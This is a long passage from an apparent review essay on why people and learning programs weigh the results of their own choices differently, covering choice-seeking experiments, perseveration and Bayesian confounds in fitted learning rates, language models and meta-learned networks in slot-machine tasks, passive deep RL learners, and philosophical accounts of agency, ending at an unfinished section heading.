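A learner that overvalues the results of its own choices might also come to value the opportunity to choose. In *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues measured how much people would give up for that opportunity. On each trial, participants first decided whether to choose between two abstract pictures or accept a third picture that the computer always selected. The selected picture then either paid money or didn't.

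In the first experiment, the computer's picture gave a reward as often as the better of the two pictures participants could choose between. The 58 participants opted to choose on 64 per cent of trials. They did so about as often (66 per cent) in a block where the computer's picture and one of the other two always gave a reward and the third never did. Choosing could not help in that block, and participants won slightly less often when they chose (98.9 per cent of the time) because they occasionally picked the wrong picture.

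This block helps rule out several explanations. If people were choosing out of curiosity, they should have lost interest once they knew what each picture paid, but their preference stayed steady. Cognitive dissonance, in which people justify a difficult decision by coming to like what they chose, should have little effect when one picture always pays and the other never does.

An ordinary Q-learner can also overvalue choice without any desire for control. Suppose two pictures in a free choice each give a reward half the time, but luck has led the learner to value them at 0.6 and 0.4. It then values choosing at 0.6, the higher of its two estimates, although the true value is 0.5. When the computer chooses, the learner has no second estimate to pick from, so its value for that option averages 0.5. But if the learner has learned that one picture always gives a reward and the other never does,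 its estimates are 1 and 0. Luck no longer inflates the higher estimate, so the preference for choosing should disappear, but it persisted in people.

In the second experiment, a new group of 36 people could miss out on rewards by choosing for themselves. The better picture in the free choice paid 75 per cent of the time throughout, while the computer's picture paid more often in later blocks.

| Chance that the computer's picture pays | Trials on which people opted to choose |
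|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would be indifferent when the computer's picture was rewarded 88 per cent of the time, so having the choice was worth about 13 percentage points in the chance of winning. Even when the computer's picture was rewarded 95 per cent of the time, 32 of the 36 participants chose for themselves at least once. At that reward rate, somebody who chose on 39 per cent of trials would lose about eight rewards in every hundred trials (0.39 × 20), even if they always picked the better free picture.

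People varied a good deal around these averages. The published version of the study, *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, explains this variation with a learning model that adds a bonus to rewards from free choices and lets people differ in how pessimistic they are about choosing badly. In the model, a pessimist values a choice as a weighted average of its best and worst options. If the best option gives a reward of 1 and the worst gives 0, and the worst has a weight of 0.1, the choice is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The computer's guaranteed reward is worth 1, so this person prefers to choose only if the bonus is more than 0.1. A model with some pessimism gave the best fit for 28 per cent of participants in the first experiment, but the researchers still needed the bonus to explain people's choices overall.

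Wanting to choose and learning more from what one chose are separate tendencies, and a person could have either without the other. Munuera and colleagues' participants preferred to choose even when they had nothing left to learn, whereas Cockburn and colleagues' participants favoured particular characters because of how they had learned about them.

In their third experiment, Munuera and colleagues reduced how much control people seemed to have over what happened after they chose. This weakened the overall preference for choosing, although people who had just opted to choose were as willing as before to do so again. Past rewards influenced people's later decisions only when they could attribute the outcome to their own choice.

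Munuera and colleagues interpret this as a desire to maintain personal control. But ignoring a reward that one's choice didn't produce can also be sensible. If a player picks the left door and the program opens the right one, a win is no evidence that the left door is good. A learner interested only in rewards should still remember what the win suggests about the right door. Offering both doors again on the next trial would show whether people learned nothing from the win or only declined to credit it to their original choice.

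## Whether the learning difference is real or produced by the models

Researchers infer learning rates from people's choices, so the rates they find depend on what else their model includes. If people repeat choices for a reason the model leaves out, the fitted learning rates will shift to account for the repetition, and people may seem to learn in a way they don't. This could undermine much of the evidence that people learn differently when they choose for themselves, because that evidence consists of fitted learning rates.

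### A habit that looks like a bias

Perseveration is the obvious candidate. When it is gradual, each choice makes the person a little more likely to choose the same option again, and the effect fades if they choose something else. Researchers model this by giving every option a choice trace, C, alongside its value, Q. After each choice, the traces change as follows:

chosen option: C ← C + τ(1 − C)

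other option: C ← C − τC

The rate τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the habit builds and fades. Neither line contains a reward, so a losing choice strengthens the habit as much as a winning one. The trace then joins the values in the decision rule:

x = β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β sets how strongly values guide the choice, and φ sets how strongly habit does. If φ is zero, there is no perseveration, and if it is negative, the person tends to switch.

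Suppose a player has a learning rate of 0.3 for both wins and losses. Both doors start with a value of 0.5 and a trace of 0, and β is 5, φ is 2 and τ is 0.3. The player opens door A twice, winning and then losing.

| After | Value of A | Trace of A | Chance of choosing A again | Value of A that gives the same chance without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the win | 0.65 | 0.30 | 79% | 0.77 |
| the loss | 0.455 | 0.51 | 69% | 0.66 |

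After the loss, the player values A slightly less than B. Based on value alone, the player would choose A 44 per cent of the time, but habit raises this to 69 per cent.

A researcher whose model has no trace has to explain the same behaviour through values. The learning rate for wins must be 0.54 for the value of A to rise from 0.5 to 0.77 after the win, and the learning rate for losses must be 0.14 for that value to fall only to 0.66 after the loss. The researcher would conclude that the player gives wins almost four times the weight of losses, when the player weighs them equally and has a habit. With real data, the learning rates are a compromise across hundreds of trials, but the error goes in the same direction.

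### Putting the habit into the model

The natural remedy is to fit a model with both uneven learning rates and perseveration. Palminteri did this in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), using 126,192 trials from 363 people in four published papers, some of which had reported the bias and others had criticised that finding. Adding perseveration made the estimated bias significantly smaller, but it remained significant in most of the nine experiments and in all nine combined. Palminteri concluded that the bias was a robust feature of human learning.

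This conclusion assumes that a model containing both processes can separate them. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) tested this assumption in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, using data from the same four papers. They fitted each participant's choices with a model that had perseveration but equal learning rates, then used the fitted model to simulate 1,001 copies of that participant. None of the copies had a bias, but the researchers still found a significant one in nearly every experiment when they fitted the copies with the combined model.

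Part of the problem was a common fitting method that favours parameter values the researcher considers plausible beforehand. Earlier studies had assumed that φ was probably within about 1 of zero. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted one of the experiments without this assumption, the average φ was 2.43. Pulling φ towards zero leaves some of the repetition unexplained, and the fitted learning rates change to account for it. Dropping the assumption reduced the false bias but didn't eliminate it.

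The rest of the problem was a lack of data. For simulated players in one common task, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, but most of these experiments had a few hundred per person. The error is mainly to misidentify perseveration as bias. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated learners with a real bias and no perseveration, the combined model didn't make the opposite error.

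A group can show a false bias even if its members don't perseverate on average. People who strongly tend to repeat their choices produce a large false bias, which can outweigh the small opposite one produced by people who tend to switch. In a simulated population with an average φ of −1, the learning rate for good news still came out 0.04 higher than the rate for bad news.

### What remains of the ten experiments

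Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore test whether the fitted bias is larger than habit alone would produce, rather than whether it is above zero. They simulate groups of unbiased people with the same habits as the real participants and calculate the average fitted bias in each group. They count the participants' average bias as significant only if fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated groups match or exceed it.

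They measured the bias in two ways. The absolute bias is the learning rate for confirming results minus the rate for disconfirming ones, and the relative bias is this difference divided by the sum of the two rates. Rates of 0.4 and 0.2 give an absolute bias of 0.2 and a relative bias of 0.33. The table shows which biases passed the new test. In some experiments, people saw only the result of their chosen option, and in others they saw the results of both.

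| Team that ran the experiment | People | Choices | Results shown | Absolute bias passes | Relative bias passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre, 2017 | 50 | free | chosen | yes | yes |
| Lefebvre, 2017 | 35 | free | chosen | yes | no |
| Palminteri, 2017 | 20 | free | chosen | no | no |
| Palminteri, 2017 | 20 | free | both | yes | yes |
| Chambon, 2020 | 24 | free and forced | chosen | no | yes |
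| Chambon, 2020 | 24 | free and forced | both | yes | no |
| Chambon, 2020 | 30 | free and forced | chosen | no | no |
| Chambon, 2020 | 20 | free | chosen | yes | yes |
| Sugawara and Katahira, 2021 | 143 | free | chosen | no | no |
| Sugawara and Katahira, 2021 | 143 | free | both | no | no |

(The last two rows are the same 143 people doing two versions of a task, which is probably why the 2023 reanalysis counted nine experiments and not ten.)

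The absolute bias passed its test in five of the ten experiments and the relative bias in four, but both passed in only three. With the older method, the absolute bias passed in six and the relative bias in eight. The bias passed both tests when Vidal-Perez and colleagues combined all ten experiments, so habit alone probably doesn't explain it.

Still, the individual results are less reassuring than the combined one. The two largest samples failed to show the bias on either measure, which a lack of participants is unlikely to explain. A bias that depends on how two learning rates are divided is also a weak basis for a theory about agency. The evidence favours a real but modest bias, averaging around 0.1 in absolute terms, but it is much less clear when the bias appears.

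### Signs in the choices themselves

Researchers have also looked for patterns of choice that would reveal a bias without fitting a model. Palminteri and Lebreton's 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argues that uneven learning rates appear across many tasks and in several species, and proposes several of these patterns. For example, a biased learner should develop a strong preference between two equally good options and be slow to switch when the better option becomes the worse one.

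In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, perseverating learners with equal learning rates showed both signs. Slow adjustment to a reversal is therefore poor evidence that somebody ignores bad news. A third sign, preferring a gamble to a safe option with the same average reward, did distinguish a learning bias from perseveration, because perseveration pushed simulated learners towards the safe option. But the bias produced a preference for the gamble only when it was larger than people typically show.

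Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a better test with four options. Two good options give 2 points on average and two bad ones give 1. Within each pair, one option's rewards vary more than the other's. People first choose between a good option and a bad one, and see both results each time. They then choose between the two good options, and between the two bad ones, without feedback.

Suppose one good option gives 1 or 3 points equally often and the other gives 1.5 or 2.5. A learner who gives confirming results one and a half times the weight of disconfirming ones will value the first at 2.2 and the second at 2.1, because each 3 counts for more than each 1. For the bad options, which the learner mostly rejects, low results are the confirming ones. If one bad option gives 0 or 2 and the other gives 0.5 or 1.5, the learner will value them at about 0.8 and 0.9. A biased learner should therefore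 prefer the more variable good option and the less variable bad option. Someone who likes risk should prefer the more variable option both times, and an unbiased learner with a habit should have no preference, because they will have chosen the two good options about equally often.

### Learning that slows down

Perseveration isn't the only process that can look like a bias. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that an ideal statistical learner can too. This learner uses Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs in proportion to the evidence. If it begins with no idea how often a door wins, its estimate after any number of results is:

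estimate = (wins + 1) / (results + 2)

The estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 2/3 after a win, and returns to 0.5 if a loss follows. This is the ordinary learning rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of earlier results from that door. The rate is the same for wins and losses, but it falls from 1/3 for the first result to 1/4 for the second and about 0.04 after twenty. A loss at that point lowers an estimate of 0.7 by 0.03, whereas a constant learning rate of 0.3 would lower it by 0.21.

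A learner like this seldom switches doors late in the game, because new results hardly change its estimates. Most models of human learning keep the learning rates constant, so they can't reproduce this steadiness by slowing down their learning. A high rate for confirming results and a low rate for disconfirming ones can also produce it, by keeping the favourite door's estimated value well ahead. Godara fitted such a model to the choices of simulated Bayesian learners and found both the tendency to learn more from good news and the confirmation bias.

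Godara also refitted human data from the 2017 experiment by Palminteri's team in which people saw both results. On a score that penalises models for extra parameters, where lower is better, the Bayesian model averaged 22.1, the confirmation model 23.3, and a model with equal and constant rates 24.6. The Bayesian model had the best score for most participants. But the differences between these averages are small compared with the differences between participants, and the biased models fitted better without the penalty. Godara doesn't claim that people are Bayesian. He expects that researchers would find less bias if their models let learning slow down, and that the best description may combine the two.

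That experiment is one of the three that passed both versions of Vidal-Perez and colleagues' test. Their simulated learners had habits but constant learning rates, so passing the test rules out habits as the explanation but not falling learning rates. The researchers acknowledge that falling learning rates can also make people stick with a choice, and suspect that this creates similar problems.

Godara suggests testing directly how much people value each option. After a game in which two doors each win half the time, a Bayesian learner should value both at about 0.5, while a biased learner should value its favourite more highly, say at 0.6. People could then learn about a new door that wins 55 per cent of the time and choose between it and their favourite. A Bayesian learner should choose the new door, while a biased learner should keep the old one. But if people learn about the new door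 by choosing it freely, the bias will inflate its value too. A habit of choosing the old door could also produce the "biased" answer. Teaching people about both doors through forced choices would avoid the habit but might also remove the bias.

### A habit confined to free choices

In *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, Chambon and colleagues found the bias only after free choices. Perseveration could also explain this result if people form habits from their own choices but not from those a computer makes for them.

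In the earlier example, the player with equal learning rates wins and then loses with door A. If the computer picks A both times, the values change as before, to 0.65 and then 0.455, but the trace stays at zero. If the player is then offered a free choice, they will take A 68 per cent of the time after the win and 44 per cent after the loss. These choices reflect equal learning from wins and losses, and a model without a trace will correctly estimate both rates at 0.3. On free trials, the same model estimated them at 0.54 and 0.14. The researcher would report a bias that appears only when people choose for themselves, although the player learns identically in both conditions.

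Falling learning rates might have a similar effect. On free trials, people mostly choose the door they already prefer, so giving extra weight to wins raises its value further above the other door's. If the computer picks both doors equally often, giving extra weight to forced wins raises both values but does little to separate them. A bias on forced trials would then do little to help a model explain why people rarely switch. Godara didn't simulate forced choices, so this is a conjecture.

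Vidal-Perez and colleagues' analysis of the ten experiments does not settle whether the learning difference is real or produced by the models. Three of the experiments include forced choices, but following the original team's preferred model, they gave all forced results a single learning rate and let both traces fade on forced trials. They therefore assumed that forced choices create neither a bias nor a habit, the two things a test would have to examine. Their analysis can show whether a bias remains after free choices, but not whether it is missing after forced ones. None of those three experiments passed on both measures, and the experiment by Chambon's team that did pass had no forced choices.

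Researchers could run a better test on the existing data by fitting separate learning rates for good and bad news on forced trials, letting forced choices leave a trace of their own, and then checking whether simulated learners with habits but no bias show the same difference between free and forced trials as people do. The task with four options could also help if people learned about some options by choosing freely and about others by watching the computer choose. A real choice-confirmation bias should then produce its characteristic preferences only for the freely chosen set, while a habit should produce them for neither set.

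A habit of pressing a certain key can't explain the bias, because the bias didn't depend on whether choosing required a movement. Any habit that explains it would have to be one of picking a certain option.

Habit would also change what the brain response means. A choice trace grows when the person chooses, before any feedback arrives, and by the same amount whatever the result. If it accounts for the difference between free and forced choices, people don't learn more from the results of their own choices, and a larger reward positivity after those choices can't reflect extra learning. Habit could also explain the preference that Cockburn and colleagues found for chosen characters over equally successful twins, since people choose winning characters more often and would form stronger habits of choosing them.

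### Whether a bias would pay

People might have evolved a confirmation bias if it earned them more rewards. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it does by simulating learners who chose between two options and saw both results. The bias brought no advantage when learners always took the option they valued more. But when their choices were noisy, biased learners earned 1.6 to 5.5 per cent more, depending on the amount of noise, than learners whose equal learning rates fell over time.

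The bias helps because it exaggerates the difference in value between options. In one of the simulations, the better option won 65 per cent of the time and the worse one 35 per cent. With learning rates of 0.35 for confirming results and 0.15 for disconfirming ones, learners came to value the better option at about 0.8, and the same rule gives the worse one a value near 0.2. The gap doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. With β at 5, as in the earlier example, the learner chooses the better option 82 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.3 and 95 per cent when it is 0.6. Doubling β would have the same effect without distorting any values, so the bias is useful mainly to a learner that can't make its choices less noisy.

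Too much bias is harmful because the learner can become stuck on the worse option, discounting every sign that it is worse. Lefebvre and colleagues derived the point at which this becomes possible for a learner that always takes the option it values more:

critical ratio = √[(1/p₋ − 1) / (1/p₊ − 1)]

The ratio is the learning rate for confirming results divided by the rate for disconfirming ones, and p₊ and p₋ are the chances of winning with the better and worse options. The critical ratio is 4 for options that win 80 and 20 per cent of the time, but only 1.5 for options that win 60 and 40 per cent of the time. A bias that is safe when the options differ greatly can therefore trap the learner when they are similar.

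Most participants in the 2017 experiment had fitted learning rates close to the combinations that earned the most in these simulations. This seems to support the idea that the bias is an adaptation, but the rates came from a model without perseveration, so a habit of repeating choices may have made participants look more biased than they were. Lefebvre and colleagues also note that when learners see only the result of the option they chose, as in most everyday decisions, whether learning more from good results than bad ones increases earnings depends on how often the options give rewards.

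*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) compared the bias with perseveration by letting simulated learners evolve in various environments. Learning more from good news was evolutionarily stable in many of them, meaning that learners with other settings didn't displace learners with this bias, while perseveration emerged less consistently. This gives some reason to expect a bias in people, but it can't show that a particular experiment has found one. Habits may also persist for reasons the simulations leave out, such as saving the effort of deciding afresh each time.

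## Artificial learners given the same comparison

People's choices show only indirectly how they learn. With a computer program, researchers may know the learning rule because they wrote it. They can also start two copies from the same point, give one the other's experience, or replay a game with a single word changed. If the program treats chosen and imposed outcomes differently, researchers have a much better chance of finding out why than they would with people.

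Programs vary in transparency. The Q-learner in the earlier examples is completely transparent. Deep reinforcement learning applies a similar rule to a neural network, whose many adjustable weights make its estimates harder to predict. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, are the least transparent of the three. Nobody gave them a rule for learning about slot machines, so researchers have to infer one from their choices, as they do with people.

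### A language model in a casino

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, gave three gambling tasks to Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic language model. They adapted the tasks from the human experiments by Lefebvre's and Chambon's teams. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only "in context", from the text of its prompt. Each prompt described a casino with two slot machines, listed the results so far and asked which machine to play next. After each choice, the researchers' program added the result to the list and sent the longer prompt.

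In the first task, each machine paid 50 cents either 25 or 75 per cent of the time. Over 50 runs, Claude's fitted learning rate averaged 0.86 for results that were better than expected and 0.08 for results that were worse. People show a smaller bias in the same direction. If a win counts as 1 and both machines start with a value of 0.5, one win at these rates raises a machine's value to 0.93. It then takes eight losses in a row to bring the value back below 0.5, so a learner like this mostly finds a machine that pays and stays with it.

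The second task also showed what the machine Claude didn't choose would have paid. Claude learned more from worse-than-expected payouts on that machine than from better-than-expected ones, the reverse of its bias for the machine it chose. People show the same confirmation pattern.

The third task compared free and forced choices. In half of the casinos, Claude played on 40 visits and somebody else played on another 40. The prompt reported the other player's results in lines such as "someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". Claude earned nothing on those visits but used the results. By the end, it lost an average of 0.02 points a visit by picking the worse machine, compared with 0.07 in casinos where it saw only its own results. On free visits, its learning rates were 0.36 for good news and 0.08 for bad. For the other player's visits, a single learning rate described its choices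 better than two. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the bias disappears when the prompt implies no agency.

### How much the estimates can bear

The evidence that the bias disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Schubert and colleagues used a score that penalises a model for every extra learning rate. Each run in these casinos included 240 free choices, so adding a second rate for forced results had to make the choices about 15 times as likely (√240) to improve the score. A small bias on forced visits could easily fall short of that threshold. If the second rate had never improved the fit, the simpler model would have had a probability of about 0.94 in every run. Its average probability was 0.78, so the second rate apparently improved the fit in some runs.

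The finding about agency also comes from a single model. Schubert and colleagues tested seven others, including GPT-4, Claude-3 Haiku and four versions of Llama-2, but only on the first task, where all seven learned more from good news than from bad. There seems to be no published replication of the free and forced comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so current models may behave differently.

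None of the fitted models included perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, which can create a false bias that appears only after free choices. A language model could repeat choices just by continuing a pattern in the text. If most lines about the model's own visits contain "you played Machine H", H is a likely continuation whatever the machine paid. The other player's visits would not create this pattern, because the researchers divided them equally between the two machines. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the learning rates.

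Similar choices can come from different processes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models learning from experience made choices similar to people's overall, but for a different reason, which was a strong tendency to follow the most recent results.

### Whether the wording is enough

Claude's only record of its earlier visits was the prompt, and its only evidence that it had chosen a machine was the word "you". According to the prompt, Claude would also keep the points from its own visits but not those from the other player's, so the two kinds of visit differed in who benefited as well as who chose.

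A programmer could separate these differences by swapping "you" and "someone else" in one list of results while keeping the wins, losses and machines identical. If Claude's next choice changed, the labels would be responsible. This test wouldn't require fitting a learning rate. Another version could let Claude keep the points from the other player's visits.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked language models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them revise their answer. The second prompt either displayed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the original and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. It had made the first choice in both cases, so its greater tendency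 to keep that choice depended on seeing it in the prompt.

The same experiment found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the casino task. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models estimating patients' risk revised their estimates more after signs of worsening than after equally strong signs of improvement. Estimating a patient's risk differs from placing a bet, but uneven updating evidently doesn't require the model to have chosen anything, and its direction depends on the task.

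Wording can also strongly affect what models choose. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. The models picked one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent under the other. Claude favoured slot machines named with the letters I and U and avoided those named X, Y and Z, until Schubert and colleagues removed those letters.

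Claude may have picked up its sensitivity to "you" from human-written training text, which presumably includes many accounts of gamblers who trust their own choices. It may even include the experiments that the tasks came from. In one study in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models read invented results in which people appeared either to avoid losses or to seek gains. Researchers could test for imitation here in a similar way, by telling a model that people learn more from other players' wins than from their own. If the model's bias then moved to the other player's visits, imitation would be a good explanation.

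Among the four Llama-2 models, the gap between the two learning rates was about 0.21 wider in those later trained on human ratings of their answers, and about 0.27 narrower in those with 70 billion weights than in those with 7 billion. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but all four chose their own machines, so choosing can't explain why their biases differed.

The closest later finding concerns attitudes rather than rewards. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed humanlike cognitive consistency, the tendency to bring attitudes into line with behaviour, and that this depended on free choice. An interesting next step would be to test whether the same models also learn differently from free and forced bets.

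### Networks that learn how to learn

To study learning without the influence of human text, Schubert and colleagues trained small networks using meta-reinforcement learning, which has two loops. In the inner loop, a network plays one game with fixed weights, and its inputs include its last action and the resulting reward. In the outer loop, an actor-critic rule adjusts the weights after each game to increase the network's reward in future games. Over thousands of games with different odds, the network learns how to learn about a new pair of machines.

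These networks earned more than Claude or people, and their fitted learning rates followed the same pattern. They learned more from good news about machines they chose and more from bad news about machines they rejected, and a single rate best fitted their learning from forced choices. Schubert and colleagues think this suggests that the bias may be rational, since training of this kind produces approximately ideal Bayesian learners.

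A problem with this argument is that each machine's chance of winning in the training games was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An ideal learner would therefore follow the Bayesian rule from Godara's analysis, which ignores who played.

If the networks came close to this ideal, they had no bias that choice could remove, and the pattern must come from fitting constant learning rates to a learner whose real rate falls. Otherwise, their behaviour is poor evidence that the bias is rational. The training also discounted later rewards, so a reward ten visits away counted for about a tenth as much as an immediate one (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). This may have encouraged the networks to settle early on a machine that paid, which can look like ignoring losses.

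Researchers could resolve this by changing the input that tells the network whether a choice was free or forced, while keeping the results the same. An ideal learner would make the same next choice either way. Schubert and colleagues suggest a more invasive test for language models, in which researchers disable the parts that respond to negative prediction errors and see whether the bias grows.

The one real difference between free and forced choices in training was that the researchers switched off the training signal on forced trials, so the actor-critic rule adjusted the weights using only the network's performance on free ones. This programming decision gave the network a learning signal tied to its own choices, as in the strictest version of the 2019 interpretation. The network could still use forced results within a game, through its inputs. People in Giersiepen's forced blocks similarly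 learned which item was better without a detectable reward positivity. These networks show that a system can restrict one learning signal to its own choices and still learn from imposed outcomes by another route, but nothing shows that the brain works like them.

### Learning from another network's experience

Other research compares networks that act with networks that only receive the results. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

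Ostrovski and colleagues paired two networks in the same way, using a form of yoked design they call "tandem" learning. The active network played Atari video games and learned from the results by a version of Q-learning. The passive network learned from the same results, in the same order and by the same rule, but played only when the researchers tested it. The networks started with different random weights. Across 57 games, the passive network generally did worse, often much worse, although the active network had learned to play from the same experience.

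Q-learning is off-policy, so its update rule doesn't depend on who acted, but a passive network can still do worse because some actions rarely appear in its data. Suppose that in some situation action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.3, but a network wrongly values B at 0.8. An active network with this error will try B. With a learning rate of 0.3 and an average result each time, its value for B falls to 0.65 after one try and 0.545 after two, and it switches to A. A passive network with the same error can correct it only when the active network tries B, which seldom happens because the active network already assigns A a higher value. Until then, the passive network overvalues B and chooses it when tested.

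A learner that stored a separate value for every action in every situation could eventually correct such mistakes, given enough examples. In a neural network, the same weights produce many values at once, so learning about common actions can distort the values of rare ones. Ostrovski and colleagues identify this combination of limited data and faulty generalisation as the main cause. They varied the setup to test it:

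| Change | Passive network's disadvantage |
|---|---|
| It uses the active network's estimates of future rewards as its targets | slightly smaller |
| The active network takes more random actions | smaller |
| It trains more often on the same data | larger |
| It generates 10–20 per cent of its own data | much smaller |
| It generates half of its own data | none |
| It shares all but its last layer with the active network | none |

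In another version, they copied a trained network, froze the original and let it continue playing while the copy learned from its games. The copy started with the same weights, so at first it behaved exactly like the player supplying its data. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Passive networks therefore had trouble even keeping a skill they already had.

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) suggests that Q-learning may be too inefficient to learn complex behaviour from another network's data. But Ostrovski and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced Q-learning with straightforward prediction of the rewards that followed each action, so Q-learning can't be the only cause.

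Later experiments help to separate the effects of the data's range and source. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten networks that each generated a tenth of a shared pool of data. In most of 55 Atari games, individual members did worse than networks trained alone. They then trained a pair of networks on one shared pool, of which one member, the passive one, generated only 10 per cent. Both learned from the same data, but the passive member still did clearly worse. The data therefore have to suit the learner's own way of acting as well as cover a wide range of situations.

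Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same disadvantage in programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. Across 31 tasks, passive programs tended to end up in situations missing from their data, where their models made poor predictions. Letting them gather more data when their surroundings looked unfamiliar largely solved the problem, and added only about 6 per cent to the data they had been given. Training them only on recordings of experts made the problem worse, because experts rarely get into trouble and so provide few examples of how to get out of it.

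Passive programs sometimes had the advantage. When the active program explored widely instead of pursuing the task, passive programs trained on its data generally outperformed it. A passive program could also learn the game Space Invaders faster than the active one because it had the successful attempts from the start.

### From programs to people

The tandem effect is unlikely to explain the door game or the human experiments with forced choices. With only two options, a person can easily see enough results from both. The passive networks also had no mechanism for reducing their prediction errors when another network acted. They learned badly because of which results they saw, whereas the reward positivity differs even when people see the same mixture of wins and losses.

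As these programs show, a learner might treat chosen and imposed outcomes differently because of the wording of a prompt, the data it learned from, a programmer's decision about when to train it, or an unsuitable model of its choices. None of these requires volition, so the difference alone can't establish volition in people. It can't rule volition out either, because people may have a mechanism that responds specifically to actions they originate, even if programs can produce similar behaviour without one. Whether any of these programs counts as an agent is a separate question.

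The tandem experiments suggest that a brain might give special weight to the results of its own choices because those results are the most likely to expose its mistakes. But the mistakes that harmed the passive networks were often overestimates, which a learner corrects when results are worse than it expected. The choice-confirmation bias slows this correction by giving such disappointing results less weight. If the active network in the example had a learning rate of 0.1 for disappointing results instead of 0.3, it would need five tries instead of two to discover that B was worse than A.

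## Whether selecting actions and learning from results makes an agent

Computer scientists call almost any program that learns from reward an agent. When Hassall and colleagues wrote of a "volitional RL agent", they were using a standard term from reinforcement learning, so the word "agent" is little evidence that the brain's learning system acts in any deeper sense. Philosophers usually require more of an agent than learning from reward, but they disagree about what else it needs.

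Suppose two copies of a Q-learner play a game in which the left door wins 80 per cent of the time and the right door 30 per cent. One copy selects a door on each trial. A mechanism then opens the same door for the other, yoked copy, which never selects, and gives it the same result. Both copies start with the same values, apply the same rule and use the same random numbers, so they end up with identical values. The yoked copy would have picked the same door on every trial if it had been able to choose.

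One difference between them is causal. If a researcher resets the selecting copy's values so that it prefers the right-hand door, it will win only 30 per cent of the time until it learns better. Resetting the yoked copy's values in the same way does not change how often it wins. *Discovering Agents* bases a formal definition of agency on experiments of this kind, in which a researcher changes one variable and checks whether another responds while everything else stays fixed.

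Another difference between the copies is that the right door would have opened if the selecting copy had preferred it, but not if the yoked copy had. This difference usually accompanies the causal one, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a backup device would open the left door if the selecting copy ever picked the right one. As long as the copy keeps picking the left door, the device does nothing and the copy causes every opening. But no other preference would have changed the result, so a researcher who tested the copy's influence by resetting its values would wrongly conclude that it had none. Philosophers use similar cases in debates about free will. If the copy still acts in this case, acting depends on what actually produces the behaviour and doesn't require the power to have changed it.

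The copies are harder to distinguish by what they represent. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. But a yoked copy with a model of the game could work out that the right door would win less often, just as the selecting copy could. The yoked copy's model would differ only if it included the fact that something else opens the doors.

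We can't tell from the description whether either copy has experiences. But if the copies were people, the yoked one could easily feel in control, because the door they favoured would open every time. Feeling like an agent is therefore different from being one, and an animal or program might act without feeling anything.

### Control over outcomes

The causal difference suggests that an agent is simply something that controls outcomes. This is close to the usual definition, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. The earlier formula for control, which subtracts the chance of success with one action from the chance with another, shows how much this idea covers.

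If agency were only control, a thermostat would be more of an agent than a student in the 2019 door game. If a cold room reaches 20 degrees within an hour 95 per cent of the time with the heating on and 5 per cent of the time with it off, the thermostat's control is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The student's control was zero.

A gambler who believes they can predict a roulette wheel can't control the colour, but they can always avoid losing more money by leaving the table. How much control they have therefore depends on which actions and outcomes we include. Their mistaken belief doesn't add to their control, but it helps explain why they bet. Betting is still something they do, so an illusion of control doesn't make a person less of an agent.

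A paralysed person who decides on the left door but can't move or signal has no control over the doors. If surgeons fit an implant that opens whichever door the person decides on, their control in the game above rises from 0 to 0.5, although they reason exactly as before. The implant gave them a way to act, but it would be strange to say it made them an agent, because they already were one.

A defender of the control view could reply that the paralysed person always controlled something, such as what to think about. But if selecting a door in one's head counts as control, the yoked copy might qualify too, provided it picks a door internally before the mechanism opens one. Control seems better suited to measuring what an agent can achieve in a given situation than to deciding whether something is an agent.

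### Learning as the source of action

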